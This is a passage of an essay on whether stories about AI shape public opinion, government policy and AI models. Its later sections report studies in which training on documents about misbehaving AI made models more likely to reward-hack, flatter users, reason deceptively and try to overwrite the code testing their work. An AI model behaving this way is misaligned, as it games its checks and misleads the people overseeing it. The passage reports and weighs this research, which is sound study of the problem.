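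Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed some 300 fictional and non-fictional works in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They sorted them into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope that AI will give us dominance over others comes with the fear that it will rise up against us. With Kate Coughlan, they then asked a representative sample of people in Britain about these eight ideas. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. Only two ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, produced more excitement than concern. The survey shows that the public and the storytellers have similar worries, but not whether the stories caused those worries or novelists write about what already worries people.

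Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons for *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons, but this is only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, Young and Carpenter also reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking for their opinions. Among heavy consumers of science fiction, the reminder strengthened the opposition. This shows an influence on survey answers given a few minutes later, but it can't show how long the effect lasts or whether it changes laws.

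The best-documented case of a story affecting government is *WarGames* (1983), a film in which a teenager connects to a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, President Reagan watched it at Camp David and asked his senior general a few days later whether something like that could really happen. After a week, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan's question set off a review that led to a presidential directive on computer security fifteen months after the film. The film prompted the question, but officials did not use it as evidence and instead examined the government's own computers.

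Personal testimony is another kind of evidence, and some of it is direct. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky wrote that when he read *True Names*, he learned how he would spend the rest of his life. This is consistent with his criticism of fictional evidence, because a story can draw someone to a subject without proving anything about it. Second-hand testimony is less reliable, as the claims about Berners-Lee and Clarke's story show.

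Many studies of "sociotechnical imaginaries", the shared pictures of a desirable future that guide a society's plans, examine the stories in government strategies. *Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, for instance, found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and massively disruptive but described different national futures. Close reading can establish what officials wrote, but showing that a narrative changed a decision would also require drafts, interviews or a comparison with a similar government that told a different story.

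### Do stories change the machines?

Branwen's HQU turns dangerous partly because it has read about dangerous AI. The text used to train real language models also includes novels, film summaries and many essays warning about AI. In a 2025 essay, *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that this text might lead models to predict that AI systems will misbehave, and then to misbehave themselves. He suggested that developers test the idea by filtering out such text or adding more examples of AI systems behaving well.

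Researchers can test how the stories affect a model by training it once with them and once without. Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. They generated one set of invented documents in which Anthropic's model Claude often does this, and another in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and some tried to overwrite the code that tested their work. Further training of the kind companies use before release removed the most severe behaviour.

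*Alignment Pretraining* (Cameron Tice and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on data with different amounts of text about AI systems behaving badly or well. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions noticeably more often in test scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

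This is much stronger evidence of influence than any of the studies of human readers, because the researchers controlled the models' training text. But the models were small by 2026 standards, and their answers about what to do in invented scenarios may differ from what they would do with real tools. Tice and colleagues also wrote much of the added material for the experiment and used a lot of it, so the result doesn't show how much difference a small collection of old novels makes.

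In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that an early version sometimes behaved as though it were in a fictional scenario from the company's own safety research. Transcripts from that research had accidentally entered the training data. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised a similar concern about fiction, writing that stories of AI rebellion might shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and so make it more likely to rebel. The transcripts in the earlier case, however, were numerous and much closer to the model's situation than any novel is.

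If the effect is real, warnings about AI could contribute to it as much as thrillers do, since both describe machines that deceive their makers. Removing all such writing from the training data would also remove much of what a model needs to recognise the danger or help researchers study it. Adding accounts of AI systems that behave well avoids that loss, and Sawyer's trilogy would presumably count as one. Separating the influence of fiction from that of the warnings would take another experiment, in which otherwise identical models are trained on the same essays about AI risk and only some are also trained on the novels.
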